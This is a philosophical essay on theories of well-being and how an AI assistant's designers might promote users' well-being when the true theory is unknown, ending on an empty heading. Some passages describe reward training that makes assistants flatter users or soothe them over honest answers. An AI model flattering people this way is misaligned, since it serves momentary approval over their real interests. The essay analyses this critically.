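# Promoting Human Well-Being with AI When the Right Theory of Well-Being Is Unknown

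## Theories of well-being and the problem of not knowing which is true

Well-being, or welfare, is how well a person's life goes for that person. Philosophers have argued for some 2,500 years about what it consists in, and most now sort the answers into three families: pleasure and freedom from pain; getting what one wants; and having certain goods, such as friendship and knowledge, that improve a life whether or not one wants or enjoys them. They still disagree about which is right. The dispute now matters in practice because people ask AI systems for advice about relationships, hard decisions and long-term goals, and a company that wants its assistant to be good for people needs some idea of what benefits them. It may be possible to benefit someone without knowing which theory is true, but that depends on how much the theories differ.

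### What "good for" means

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* classes well-being as prudential value, the value something has for the person whose life it is, and separates it from moral and aesthetic value. Giving money to charity may be morally good, for example, but that leaves open whether it is good for the donor. Heathwood's *Happiness and Well-Being* describes Korva, a student who comes to think that eating factory-farmed meat is wrong. If she gives it up, she enjoys her meals less, sees less of the friends and family who tease her about it, and becomes less healthy. If she keeps eating it, she lives comfortably and rarely thinks about the matter. Heathwood stipulates that the moral case against the meat is strong, so giving it up makes for the morally better life. But continuing to eat it is better for Korva, and theories of well-being are only about what is better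 for the person living the life.

Philosophers also distinguish what is good in itself (intrinsically good) from what is good as a means (instrumentally good). Heathwood tells them apart by imagining the thing without its usual effects. Winning the lottery does the winner no good if all the money is immediately lost in a bad investment, so winning is good only as a means. Heathwood argues that the same is true of health. He imagines Giles, who lies in a coma for two days and then dies, and asks whether Giles would have been any worse off during those days with a slight bruise on one kidney. Heathwood thinks not, and concludes that health matters for what it makes possible. Some philosophers do count health as good in itself, but hardly anyone doubts that it is good as a means. People who agree that health, safety and knowledge make lives better often disagree about why.

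### Three families of theories

The usual threefold division follows the philosopher Derek Parfit, who set it out in 1984.

**Hedonism** is the theory that only pleasant experience is good for a person in itself, and only unpleasant experience is bad. It is appealing because agony is bad primarily because of how it feels, and it is hard to see how something that never affects a person's experience could make her life better or worse. The best-known objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, from 1974, which would give you any experiences you liked for the rest of your life, such as writing a great novel, without your knowing that you were inside it. Hedonism seems to imply that you should get in, as far as your own good is concerned, but most people would not want to. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, from a 2020 poll of professional philosophers, 77% of those who answered the question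 would not enter and 13% would.

That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because respondents were asked whether they would enter the machine, and a person might refuse out of duty to others. *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2020), a short guide from the Happier Lives Institute, which studies how to raise well-being, removes that reason by asking readers to imagine that they are the last person alive. Hedonists also reply that people who chase pleasure directly tend to miss it, so people do better to care about real novels and real friends for their own sake. The intuition against the machine may come from this useful habit and tell us nothing about what is good for us. Bronsteen, Leiter and their two colleagues report in *The Folk Theory of Well-Being* that one of them accepts Nozick's argument, two reject it and one is unsure.

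**Desire theories** hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person's desires are fulfilled. They can explain what is wrong with life in the experience machine, since someone who wants to write a novel does not get what she wants by hallucinating one. The simplest version counts whatever a person actually wants, and the standard objection to it is Parfit's case of the addict. Suppose you could take a drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving every morning, which a free and endless supply then satisfies. You would fulfill thousands of desires, but it seems absurd to say that your life would be better for it. One response is to give priority to global desires, which concern the shape of one's life as a whole, such as the desire not to be an addict. But a monk who has lived in a monastery since early childhood may have a global desire to stay there only because he cannot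 imagine any other life.

Many desire theorists therefore count only the desires a person would have if she were informed. John Rawls made famous a difficult case for this version, in which a brilliant mathematician knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Some philosophers accept that counting grass would be the best life for her, while others think the case refutes the theory. A more general objection is that desire theorists have the explanation backwards. We want to write a great novel because we think it is worth doing, and our wanting it doesn't make it so.

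**Objective-list theories** start from that complaint. They hold that certain things are good for people whether or not people enjoy or want them, and that a good life contains plenty of these things. The philosopher William Frankena's list had eighteen entries, including knowledge, friendship, freedom, beauty and adventure. Perfectionists say that things belong on the list because they develop human nature. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier et al., 2026) treats perfectionism as a separate, fourth family. The experience machine and the grass-counter pose no difficulty for either view.

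Objective list theories have difficulty with people who get no enjoyment or anything else they want from the goods on the list. Heathwood describes Ira, a happy autistic man who kept up friendships through his twenties because other people had told him to. He took no pleasure in them, they got him nothing else he wanted, and when he let them lapse he wondered why he had waited. Heathwood is confident that these friendships did him no good. A defender of the list can answer that friendship includes caring about one's friend, so Ira never really had the good in question. This answer does not work for Heathwood's other case, a student who learns medieval Japanese history out of duty and never finds it interesting or useful, because she does have the knowledge. Some philosophers respond with a hybrid theory, on which the goods on the list benefit people only when people enjoy or want them. Others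 accept that the theory is elitist but say it may still be true. An objective list theory does not by itself justify interfering in people's lives, since autonomy can be on the list, and a view about what is good for people leaves open whether it is right to push them towards it.

Social scientists and governments often use life satisfaction, a person's overall judgment of how her life is going, which seems to belong to none of the three. It differs from hedonism because a judgment about one's life is not the same as feeling good from day to day. Plant (2025), in *Life satisfaction and its discontents*, argues that life-satisfaction theories are indistinguishable from global desire theories, since to be satisfied with your life is to find that it meets your overall desires about it. If Plant is right, life-satisfaction theories share the weaknesses of global desire theories. They would imply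 that a person could make her life go very well by wanting only trivial things, and that a dog, which presumably has no view of its life as a whole, has no well-being.

### One life, rated five ways

Marta, an invented example, is fifty-eight, works part-time in a garden centre and lives alone. She has one old friend, whom she phones now and then. She walks, watches television and makes no plans. She is content, and says so when asked.

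A hedonist rates Marta's life highly, provided she actually feels content from hour to hour and does not merely say so. An actual-desire theorist agrees because Marta has the little she wants, and so does anyone who judges well-being by life satisfaction. An objective-list theorist rates her life as mediocre because it has little friendship or achievement, even if pleasure is also on the list. An informed-desire theorist cannot yet judge it. If Marta once had close friends and absorbing work and was glad to be rid of them, her life is going well. If she is more like the monk and has never known either, she might much prefer a different life if she knew what it was like, but no one can observe what she would prefer.

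These ratings lead to different advice. Suppose Marta asks an assistant whether she should get out more. A hedonist might think the honest answer is that she is fine as she is, and that pressing her would risk spoiling something good, while an objective-list theorist would think an assistant that only reassures her has failed her.

### Why an assistant's designers cannot stay neutral

Developers train most assistants partly on comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters choose the answer they prefer, and training makes similar answers more likely. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this rewards whatever pleases the user in the next turn. They imagine a user who repeatedly asks for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. Raters prefer the soothing answer every time, and each one may be harmless, but over weeks such answers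 can delay an honest look at the situation.

A rater's choice is evidence of an actual, momentary desire, and the rater may not be the user who gets the advice. Using this evidence comes closest to a simple form of desire theory that hardly any philosophers now defend. Asking about users' mood after a chat instead favours hedonism, and asking later how satisfied they are with life favours a theory based on global desires. Scoring what users learn, or how often they see their friends, amounts to using an objective list. Time spent in the app fits none of the theories, although a company may assume that people spend time on what they want.

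Anderson and colleagues want providers to offer an opt-in mode that aims at long-term well-being. They say this requires no commitment to a single philosophical doctrine, which is only partly true. Aiming at the long term is neutral between theories, since even a hedonist can agree that tonight's pleasure is a poor guide to a lifetime's. But a developer still has to decide what to look for at the end of that period. For studies, Anderson and colleagues suggest two established questionnaires, the PERMA Profiler and the Satisfaction with Life Scale. The Profiler covers positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment, so it is close to an objective list. The Scale measures how people judge their lives as a whole. Marta would probably score well on the Scale and badly on much of the Profiler.

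Laukkonen and colleagues, who include staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, also decline to choose a theory, and warn that training AI towards a single proxy such as happiness may distort the flourishing it is meant to promote. They hope that the elements of flourishing support one another, with virtues helping people reach worthwhile goals, and reaching those goals bringing satisfaction and happiness. This is an empirical claim that surely holds for many lives, but Marta is content without most of the earlier steps.

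People can also come to treat a measure of well-being as a theory of well-being without anyone arguing for the change. Bronsteen and colleagues, drawing on the philosopher L. W. Sumner, recount that economists first used preferences as a stand-in for happiness because they thought happiness was impossible to measure, whereas choices could be observed. By this account, economists and philosophers forgot the original reason over the twentieth century and came to treat the satisfaction of preferences as well-being itself. Companies that collect ratings because they are cheap could come to treat good ratings the same way.

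Nobody is likely to settle which theory is true in time to help, because AI products are already in wide use. Laukkonen and colleagues cite an estimate that more than a billion people use standalone AI systems each month. Asking the public does not settle the question either. Bronsteen and colleagues gave people short stories about a painter named Richard, varying how happy he was, how much he had wanted to paint and how successful he became, and asked them to rate how well his life had gone for him from 1 to 7. All three affected the ratings, and happiness had the largest effect. This suggests that ordinary people are pluralists who lean towards hedonism. But professional success was the only objective-list good tested, and a story about lost friends or false beliefs might have produced a different balance.

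### What a robust target is

A designer who cannot wait to learn which theory of well-being is right can look for a robust target, something reasonable to promote whichever of the main theories is true. "Reasonable" can mean at least three things here, and a target can be reasonable in one sense but not another. The table gives made-up scores for three courses of action open to Marta. Each score is the gain or loss in her well-being if the theory heading that column is true. The average treats the three theories as equally likely.

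| Course of action | Hedonism | Desire theory | Objective list | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hard evening degree | −6 | +2 | +10 | +2 |
| A weekly choir | +1 | +1 | +3 | +1.7 |
| No change | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The strongest kind of robust target is an option that is best on every theory. Choosing it requires no view about how likely each theory is, or about how a point on one theory compares with a point on another. None of Marta's three courses qualifies, because a hedonist would pick the choir and supporters of the other theories would pick the degree. If she had a severe toothache, though, treating it might well be best on every theory.

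Choosing the option that is *best on average across the theories* favors the degree, even though it would make Marta miserable. This result depends on the probabilities, and on the assumption that the ten points in the last column are worth more than the six lost in the first. If hedonism is a little more likely than the other theories, or if its points count for more, the choir scores higher than the degree.

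One standard is to rule out any option that is very bad on some theory. If a loss of five points or more counts as very bad, this excludes the degree but allows both the choir and doing nothing. Because the standard only rules options out, it often leaves a designer with several safe options and no reason to prefer the useful ones. It also requires a judgment about where "very bad" begins on each theory.

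Claims that the theories agree are often weaker than any of these. The Happier Lives Institute points out that someone who is happy, successful, wise and loved has high well-being on every plausible theory. That is true, but it describes a life that already has all of these goods, so it gives Marta little help in choosing what to do next.

Several strategies aim at targets that make sense even when the right theory of well-being is unknown. An adviser can give each theory a credence, a degree of confidence between 0 and 1, and choose the option that does best on the weighted average. An adviser can also promote particular goods, such as close relationships, that all the main theories recommend for their own reasons. Political philosophers and development economists have often preferred to give people resources and capabilities, which are real opportunities to do or be something, and let them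 decide how to use them. Some machine-learning researchers would have a system keep a person's options open, which they measure as empowerment, or how much her actions can influence what happens next. Another strategy puts preventing clear harms first, on the grounds that people agree more readily about what ruins a life than about what perfects one. An assistant could also defer to the person's reflective endorsement, which is what she would approve of after informed and unhurried thought, free of manipulation.

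## Maximizing expected well-being across theories

An adviser who cannot tell which theory of well-being is true can let every theory count in proportion to how likely it is. Take one option, such as Marta's choir, and ask how good it would be for her on each theory. Multiply each answer by one's credence in that theory, then add up the results. Do the same for her other options and choose the one with the largest sum. If C₁ is the credence in the first theory and V₁(A) is the value of option A on that theory, the expected value of A is

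EV(A) = C₁ × V₁(A) + C₂ × V₂(A) + …

The averages given above for Marta's three courses of action come from this rule, with a credence of one-third in each theory.

Philosophers developed the rule for moral questions. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) defends a version of it as the default for people unsure which moral theory is right. The rule is modeled on expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice when the facts are uncertain, and much of its appeal comes from how well that theory handles ordinary risks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* retells the case of Jill, a doctor with three drugs for a patient's minor skin complaint. Drug A will bring partial relief. One of drugs B and C will cure him completely and the other will kill him, but Jill can't tell which is which. If death counts as −100, a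 partial cure as +90 and a full cure as +100, then B and C each have an expected value of 0, against 90 for A. Jill should prescribe A, even though she knows it is not the best drug. By the same reasoning, an adviser could recommend something that is best on no theory of well-being but fairly good on all of them.

The rule is easier to apply when the uncertainty is only about well-being than when it is also about which moral theory is true. A utilitarian ranks actions by the total well-being they produce, while a Kantian asks whether an action satisfies or violates a moral law, and does not hold that murder is ten times as wrong as lying. It is hard to say what adding a utilitarian score to a Kantian verdict would mean. Hedonists and desire theorists both want to know how good something is for a person, so it makes sense to say that a pleasure nobody wanted is worth more on hedonism than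 on a desire theory. The uncertainty can be even narrower, as when someone is sure that hedonism is true but unsure how much different pleasures are worth.

### The museum and the spa

The literature on moral uncertainty contains an example of this narrow kind. John Stuart Mill held that higher pleasures, such as those of art and intellectual work, are worth more than lower ones, such as food or a warm bath. A quantitative hedonist counts only the amount of pleasure. A woman with a free afternoon can go to a museum or to a spa, where the pleasure would be slightly more intense.

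| | Mill's hedonism | Quantitative hedonism |
|---|---|---|
| Museum | 10 | 4 |
| Spa | 2 | 5 |

If she gives each view a credence of one-half, the museum scores 7 and the spa scores 3.5. The museum is eight points better on Mill's view and one point worse on the other, so it scores higher whenever her credence in Mill's view exceeds 1/9. Even if she were 85% sure that Mill was wrong, the museum would still score higher.

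That result depends on how the numbers on one view compare with the numbers on the other. Hedden, in *Does MITE Make Right?*, explains why the theories don't determine this comparison. A theory of value usually gives an ordering of outcomes and gambles, and if one set of numbers represents that ordering, so does any set obtained by adding a constant or multiplying by a positive number, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. Adding a constant to one theory's numbers doesn't affect the choice, because it raises the museum and the spa equally, but multiplying them can, because it changes how far apart the two options are. Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, separates this scale problem from the problem that some theories measure different kinds of thing. Limiting the uncertainty to theories of well-being removes the second problem, but the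 scale problem remains even when the theories agree on what they are measuring.

We could try to put the two views on a common scale by finding something they value equally. Perhaps Mill agreed with other hedonists about the value of a warm bath and valued art more. The spa should then score 5 on both views, so we multiply Mill's scores by 2.5. The museum now scores 25 on his view, and it wins if our credence in that view is above 1/21, or about 5%. Or perhaps Mill agreed with other hedonists about art and valued the bath less. The museum should then score 4 on both views, so Mill's scores shrink to 4 for the museum and 0.8 for the spa, and the museum wins only if our credence in his view is above about 24%. Both interpretations fit what Mill said about the ranking of pleasures.

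### Giving each theory an equal say

Another approach adjusts the scales so that each theory has the same influence, apart from its probability, without needing a shared value. Owen Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord proposed in 2020 that every theory's scores should have the same variance, the average squared distance from their mean.

In the museum table, Mill's scores average 6 and each lies 4 points from that average. The quantitative hedonist's average is 4.5 and each score lies half a point away. Subtract the averages and divide by those distances, and the table becomes:

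| | Mill's hedonism | Quantitative hedonism |
|---|---|---|
| Museum | +1 | −1 |
| Spa | −1 | +1 |

The rule now favors the museum only if the credence in Mill's view exceeds 1/2. A woman with 30% credence in it should go to the museum on the original numbers but to the spa on the rescaled ones, although neither her beliefs nor the theories' rankings have changed. Equalizing the variance always has this effect when there are only two options. Every theory that ranks one above the other then places them two units apart, so the rule favors whichever option has more credence behind it.

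Adding an option that nobody would choose can move the threshold again. Suppose the third option is an afternoon at home with an untreated toothache, which both views score at −10. Most of the variation in each column now comes from the toothache, so the adjustment stretches the small difference between museum and spa on the quantitative view much less than before. The museum is now the best option at any credence in Mill's view above about 13%. The worse the toothache, the closer the threshold gets to the original 1/9.

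It would be odd if adding a toothache to the list of options changed the best way to spend an afternoon. The 2020 proposal avoids this by taking the variance over all possible options, not only those on the menu. But there are infinitely many possible options, and as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, someone has to decide how much weight each region of that space gets. There may be no principled way to decide. The philosopher Ted Lockhart's older proposal has a similar problem with menus, because it makes the gap between the best and worst options in each choice the same size on every theory. It can lead a person through a series of choices that leaves her worse off, according to every theory she takes seriously, than another series she could have chosen.

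The toothache also suggests a better method, at least for well-being. If both kinds of hedonist agree on how bad a toothache is, it can serve as a common unit. This "common ground" approach works best when one theory extends another. An objective-list theorist who counts pleasure, friendship and knowledge can agree with a hedonist about what an hour of pleasure is worth and then add the rest. The approach works less well between a hedonist and a desire theorist. Both think a toothache is bad for nearly everyone, but for different reasons, and neither theory implies that it is equally bad according to both. Hedden compares this with judging whether two people are in equal pain, where we can at least look for similar behavior and nerve activity. He doubts that similar evidence exists for theories.

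In 2020, the philosopher Jennifer Carr proposed a way to avoid comparing value across theories, which is to spread credence over particular evaluative claims instead of whole theories. Aboodi (2022), in *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison*, describes her view and objects to part of it. Applied to the afternoon, it would mean asking directly how good the museum would be for this woman. If she thinks it equally likely to be worth 10 or 4, its expected value is 7, and nobody has to convert Mill's points into another theory's because there is only one scale. Aboodi replies that she still needs a reason to think that 10 and 4 belong on one scale, and that this need isn't specific to theories. He nevertheless thinks that people can put Carr's method into practice. It seems to match how people ordinarily make such choices, since a person deciding how to spend a Saturday weighs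 art against comfort without first reconstructing Mill. But her sense of how much art matters then takes the place of a conversion rate, and an adviser who relies on it should be ready to defend it.

### Other rules for the same choice

Converting between theories is hard to justify, so it makes sense to look for a rule that doesn't require it. The table shows how much credence in Mill's view is needed to choose the museum under each rule.

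| Rule | Original scores | Equal variance |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | above 1/9 | above 1/2 |
| Dominance | no verdict | no verdict |
| Favorite theory | above 1/2 | above 1/2 |
| Maximin | any credence | tie |
| Minimax regret | any credence | tie |

Dominance rules out an option if another is at least as good on every theory and better on at least one. It is the least controversial of the rules because it needs no common unit and no credences. It cannot decide between the museum and the spa, since neither dominates the other. On Marta's made-up scores, the choir is better for her than no change on all three theories, so an adviser can set aside "no change" without any view about how the theories compare. Dominance cannot decide between the choir and the evening degree.

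The favorite-theory rule is to act on whichever theory one finds most probable and ignore the rest. It also needs no common unit, but it ignores how much is at stake. If the woman's credence in Mill's view is 49%, she goes to the spa, although on the original scores the museum's expected value is about 6.9 and the spa's about 3.5. The result can also depend on how finely she divides the theories. Suppose she has a credence of 40% in quantitative hedonism and 20% in each of three versions of Mill's view, which differ only over how large the premium for art should be. Under the rule she would still go to the spa, although she is 60% sure that the museum is better. She could instead choose the option most likely to be best, which here is the museum, but that would still ignore the stakes. Johan Gustafsson, who defended the favorite-theory rule with Olle Torpman in 2014, gave it up in 2022 because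 it can recommend a series of choices that is worse in expectation, on every theory the person takes seriously, than another series open to her.

Maximin selects the option whose worst score is highest. The museum's worst score is 4 and the spa's is 2, so maximin selects the museum. MacAskill and colleagues mention it as a possible rule for someone who has no idea what credences to assign. It is a poor rule for anyone who does have credences, because a theory they consider almost certainly false can determine the choice. It also requires that levels, not only differences, be comparable across theories. Subtracting 3 from both of the quantitative hedonist's scores doesn't change the difference between them, but it lowers the museum's worst score to 1 while the spa's stays at 2, so maximin then selects the spa.

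Minimax regret instead recommends the option with the smallest worst-case loss from choosing wrongly. The woman could lose at most 1 point by choosing the museum and at most 8 by choosing the spa, so the rule favors the museum. Adding a constant to all of one theory's scores doesn't affect the recommendation, but multiplying them can. If the quantitative hedonist's scores were ten times larger, she could lose up to 10 points by choosing the museum and still only 8 by choosing the spa, so the rule would favor the spa.

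The disagreement between the rules matters less when one theory is clearly more likely than the other and also has more at stake. If the woman's credence in Mill's view is above 1/2, every rule that reaches a verdict on the original scores favors the museum. The choice is harder when her credence is between 1/9 and 1/2, because the less likely theory then has more at stake. Where the rules agree, she also doesn't need to know which one to follow. The philosopher Brian Weatherson thinks that doubts about which rule to follow defeat the whole project, since a person would need a further rule for her uncertainty about rules, then another for that one, and so on without end. Others argue that taking some of one's uncertainties into account is better than taking none.

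### Unlikely theories with a great deal at stake

In the museum case, the expected-value rule lets a view with a credence of 15% prevail. Many people find that reasonable, just as it is reasonable to wear a seatbelt on a trip that will almost certainly be uneventful. But the same rule can produce absurd results when the stakes are large enough. Makins imagines a lottery winner deciding between an effective malaria charity and her own family. On an impartial moral theory, the charity scores 1,000 and the family 10. On a theory that favors relatives, the charity scores 40 and the family 60. If her credences in the two theories are 0.4 and 0.6, the charity's expected score is 424 and the family's is 40. With these scores, the rule would favor the charity unless her credence in the impartial theory fell below about 2%.

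If an AI adviser maximizes expected well-being across theories, an extreme theory can determine its advice even when the adviser thinks that theory is very unlikely. Suppose that on one theory a life of religious devotion is worth 1,000 points more than any other life, while on every other theory devotion would make a particular person 10 points worse off. An adviser with only 1% credence in the religious theory would have to recommend devotion, because the expected gain (0.01 × 1,000 = 10) exceeds the expected loss (0.99 × 10 = 9.9). Someone could therefore control the adviser's recommendations by persuading it to give a little credence to a sufficiently extreme theory.

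Sometimes the swamping comes only from the choice of units. Hedden shows this with two views that rank populations, one by total happiness and the other by average happiness. If a policy would raise the population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halve average happiness, and one uses the totals and averages as scores, the rule recommends the policy unless one is more than 99.9999999916% sure that the average view is right. A similar problem arises within a single life. For example, a treatment might extend a man's life from 70 years to 90 but lower his average happiness from 6 to 5. The total rises from 420 to 450 and the average falls by 1, so a credence of just over 3% in the total view is enough to recommend the treatment. If we count his life in days instead of years, the total rises by 10,950 and a credence of 0.01% is enough, even though the unit of time should not affect whether he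 accepts.

Equalizing the variance would prevent this, but it brings back the difficulties about possible options. Makins instead proposes replacing the value a theory assigns to an option with how much the person would want that option, all things considered, if she supposed the theory to be true. The rest of the calculation stays the same. A person can suppose that the religious theory is true without wanting devotion a hundred times more than anything else, so the theory no longer automatically outweighs the others. The scale problem also shrinks, because the numbers now all measure the strength of her desires. Some philosophers doubt that a desire held under one supposition can be compared with a desire held under another. Makins answers that people make such comparisons all the time, for example when they want to go to the beach much more if it's sunny than if it's raining.

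This is a good account of what it is rational for her to choose, but less clearly an account of what would be good for her. If she cares little about her own well-being, or would be unmoved by the thought that friendship matters in itself, a theory that gives friendship great weight will have little effect on the result even if it is true. An adviser who uses her desires in this way has partly adopted a desire theory of well-being.

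### Whether it is rational to hedge about one's own good

Every rule discussed so far, apart from favorite theory, has a person hedge between views about what is good for her. Weatherson (2014), in *Running Risks Morally*, argues that she need not. He first describes Ricky, who is baking himself a cake and has an unmarked bottle that almost certainly contains sweetener but might contain arsenic. It would plainly be irrational for Ricky to use it. Bruce, by contrast, can visit a gallery or play video games with friends, which he would enjoy more. He is almost certain that only health, happiness and friendship matter for his welfare, but he has a nagging worry that Mill was right about higher pleasures. Weatherson supposes that Bruce's preferred view is correct, and holds that he is perfectly rational to ignore the worry and play the games.

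Weatherson thinks the cases differ in what would motivate each man to be cautious. Ricky wants to stay alive, and avoiding the bottle serves that desire. Bruce would go to the gallery only out of a desire for his own welfare, whatever that turns out to be. Weatherson finds this desire perverse. He thinks a sensible person wants health, happiness and friends directly, just as a good person saves a drowning child for the child's sake and not in order to do the right thing.

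This is a serious objection, and it may well be right about how most people should live day to day. But it is less persuasive for an adviser. A parent choosing a school may be quite unsure whether achievement or contentment matters more for her child, and it isn't perverse for her to want whatever is actually good for him. An adviser acting for someone else's benefit is in much the same position. Even when thinking about their own lives, people wonder in their forties whether they have been wanting the wrong things, and they would hardly be more rational if they never asked.

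Weatherson's verdict also depends on Bruce being right. Weatherson thinks people should act on the truth, not simply on the theory they find most probable, so he would not say the same of a man who ignored Mill when Mill was correct. That doesn't help an adviser who doesn't know which theory is correct. The expected-value rule can also lead to the same choice as Weatherson's view. Bruce gives Mill little credence, and if that credence were below 1/9 and the stakes were those in the museum table, then under the expected-value rule he should also play video games.

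### What an assistant would need

For an AI system to apply the rule, someone has to supply a list of theories, a credence in each, a way of putting the theories on one scale and a forecast of how each option would affect the user's life. Hedden's version of the formula includes the forecast. It first averages over possible outcomes within each theory, weighting each outcome's value by the probability that the option leads to it, and then averages across theories.

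Predicting what will happen to a person can matter as much as knowing which theory of well-being is right. Marta's evening degree scored +10 on the objective list, which assumed that she would finish it. If she has a 40% chance of dropping out, and dropping out scores 0, the degree's expected score on the list falls to 6. With the other two scores unchanged, its average drops from 2 to about 0.7, below the choir's 1.7. An assistant often knows little about whether a stranger will finish a degree, so it could have the right credences in the theories and still give bad advice.

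Maximizing expected well-being also requires deciding whose credences to use. MacAskill and colleagues leave open whether their account applies to the credences a decision-maker actually has or to those that the evidence supports. A developer could use its own staff's credences, but these would shape the advice given to every user, and so would any mistakes in them. Surveys of philosophers cover particular cases, such as the experience machine, and turning the answers into a credence for each theory takes further judgment. Asking the model for its credences would not be neutral either, because its answers would partly reflect what raters liked during training.

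There is a strong case for using the user's own credences, because it is her life. The choice of credences makes a large difference in Marta's case. On the original scores, if she puts 80% on the objective list and 10% on each of the other theories, the degree beats the choir by 7.6 to 2.6. If she puts 80% on hedonism instead, the choir beats the degree by 1.2 to −3.6. In a related debate about risk, Lara Buchak has argued that someone who decides for another person should use that person's own attitude to risk, while Luc Bovens thinks it reasonable to be more cautious on someone else's behalf than that person would be for herself. Neither was writing about credences in theories of well-being, but Buchak's position extends to them fairly easily. But hardly anyone has such credences ready to report, and a woman who learned early in life that her own pleasure doesn't matter would receive advice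 based on that belief.

An assistant would not have to do this arithmetic during a conversation. Philosophers distinguish a criterion, which determines which choice is right, from a decision procedure, which is a method for reaching it. A developer could use the rule only as a criterion, to score sample answers in training. The developer could then repeat the scoring with different credences and conversions between the theories, and see which recommendations stay the same.

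## Goods that all the main theories recommend

Recommendations are easiest to defend when they do not depend on how likely a developer thinks each theory of well-being is to be true. All the main theories seem to recommend health, close relationships and agency (the ability to make choices about one's own life and act on them).

Theorists can agree that a good is worth promoting but disagree about how it relates to well-being. It may be part of well-being (good in itself), a cause of it (good as a means) or only evidence that a life is going well. A tidy kitchen can be a sign that a depressed man is recovering, but cleaning it for him won't cure his depression. These differences matter to an adviser because a good that only causes well-being is no longer worth promoting once it stops doing so.

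### Health, relationships and agency

A hedonist promotes health because illness hurts and healthy people can do more of what they enjoy. On her view, health is only a cause of well-being, so a bruised kidney would not make Heathwood's comatose Giles any worse off. A desire theorist promotes health because most people want it and because almost any other desire is easier to fulfill for someone who isn't ill. On this theory, health is part of well-being for a person who wants it for its own sake, but only a cause of it for a person who wants it just to keep working.

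Objective-list theorists disagree about whether health is good in itself. The Happier Lives Institute names it among the classic entries on the list, along with success, friendship, knowledge and virtuous behavior. A theorist who includes it may have to say that the bruise would make Giles's life slightly worse. Others leave it off but still promote it, because sick people find it hard to see their friends or learn anything. Health is so useful that this disagreement rarely affects what anyone should do. For example, all of these theorists would send Marta to a doctor if she had chest pains.

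Relationships matter to a hedonist because company is a dependable source of pleasure and loneliness is painful. A hedonist can also treat friendship as evidence of pleasure. If Marta keeps phoning her old friend, she probably enjoys the calls, although Ira, in Heathwood's example, kept up friendships for years without enjoying them. A desire theorist would say that friendship is usually part of well-being because most people want friends for their own sake. Friends also help each other get other things they want. Most objective lists include friendship as part of well-being.

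Suppose Marta's friend has come to find their calls a chore but hides it perfectly. A hedonist has to say that Marta has lost nothing, as long as she still enjoys the calls. A desire theorist would say she is worse off if she wants a friend who cares about her. An objective-list theorist would also say she is worse off, because one-sided affection isn't friendship. In everyday life the three would seldom give different advice, because indifference is hard to hide for long.

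Agency has the weakest support of the three goods. A hedonist values it because people usually enjoy what they choose and dislike being ordered about. A desire theorist values it mainly as a means, since other people can also fulfill a person's desires. Agency is part of her well-being only if she wants to run her own life, as many people do. Objective-list theorists often count autonomy as good in itself. On this view, a woman who chose her own career has something she would lack if her parents had chosen it for her, even if she had been equally happy in it.

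| Good | Hedonism | Desire theory | Objective list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Cause | Part if wanted for its own sake; also a cause | Part on some lists; a cause on all |
| Close relationships | Cause; keeping them up is evidence of enjoyment | Part for most people; also a cause | Part; also a cause of other goods |
| Agency | Cause; choices are evidence of what a person enjoys | Cause; part if she wants to run her own life | Part on many lists; also a cause |

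A hedonist has reason to promote these goods only because they cause pleasure or prevent pain. The hedonist case for agency therefore depends on facts that could change. John Stuart Mill argued that an ordinary person knows far more about her own good than any outsider could. But an assistant that had read ten years of someone's messages might predict better than she could which job she would enjoy. A hedonist would then have less reason to leave the choice to her, while a theorist who counts autonomy as good in itself would have as much reason as before.

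### Agreeing for different reasons

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls agreement of this sort an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people accept the same principle although they disagree, or are unsure, about the deeper questions that would justify it. He has used the idea to argue that regulators should presume that each person is the best judge of what is good for her, provided that she is well enough informed and free enough of biases such as undue optimism. A hedonist can accept this because people usually know what they enjoy. A desire theorist can accept it because an informed choice is good evidence of what someone wants, and an objective-list theorist can accept it because there are many ways to live well.

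The same reasoning applies to a principle such as "help people keep their friends," which lets a team of designers with different philosophical views start work. But people who accept a principle for different reasons will make different exceptions to it. Sunstein thinks regulators may set his presumption aside when people's choices lead to lives that are bad on any reasonable view, such as painful, brutal and short ones. A strict actual-desire theorist would not accept that exception for someone who really wanted such a life. The designers would not discover that they disagreed about friendship until someone like Ira used their product.

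### Why the theories might converge

Some philosophers claim that the major theories agree on much more than three goods. Daniel Haybron and Valerie Tiberius, who write about well-being policy, hold that these theories agree in practice on what matters most for most people. This claim allows for disagreement about minor goods and about unusual people. They also think that governments should not assume any one theory of well-being when they make policy.

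The main theories recommend many of the same goods because people mostly want things that others also consider worthwhile, tend to feel better when they get what they want, and come to want more of what felt good. This overlap may also help explain why the dispute between the theories has lasted so long. A hedonist can say that friendship seems good in itself only because it is so reliably pleasant, and a desire theorist can say that pleasure is good only because people want it. Everyday cases rarely show either of them to be wrong, so philosophers turn to thought experiments such as the experience machine.

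Laukkonen and colleagues more ambitiously hope that AI can support a cycle in which virtues lead to meaningful goals, then to satisfaction, and then to happiness. Each stage belongs to a different family of theories. Virtues belong to perfectionism, meaningful goals to the objective list, satisfaction to desire theory, and happiness to hedonism. If the cycle works, an AI system that helped people develop their virtues would benefit them on all four views.

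Virtue leads to happiness in this cycle through three causal links, any of which can fail. If each link held for 80% of people, independently of the others, virtue would lead to happiness for only about 51%. Laukkonen and colleagues also warn that people's preferences and their well-being often diverge, since users may prefer flattery to the truth or a quick answer to real understanding. A flattered user gets what she wants without becoming wiser or achieving anything. They could reply that the cycle is about considered desires, including desires about which desires to have. That would make the cycle more plausible, but it would be harder for an assistant to tell whether a user was in it.

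### Evidence from people's goals

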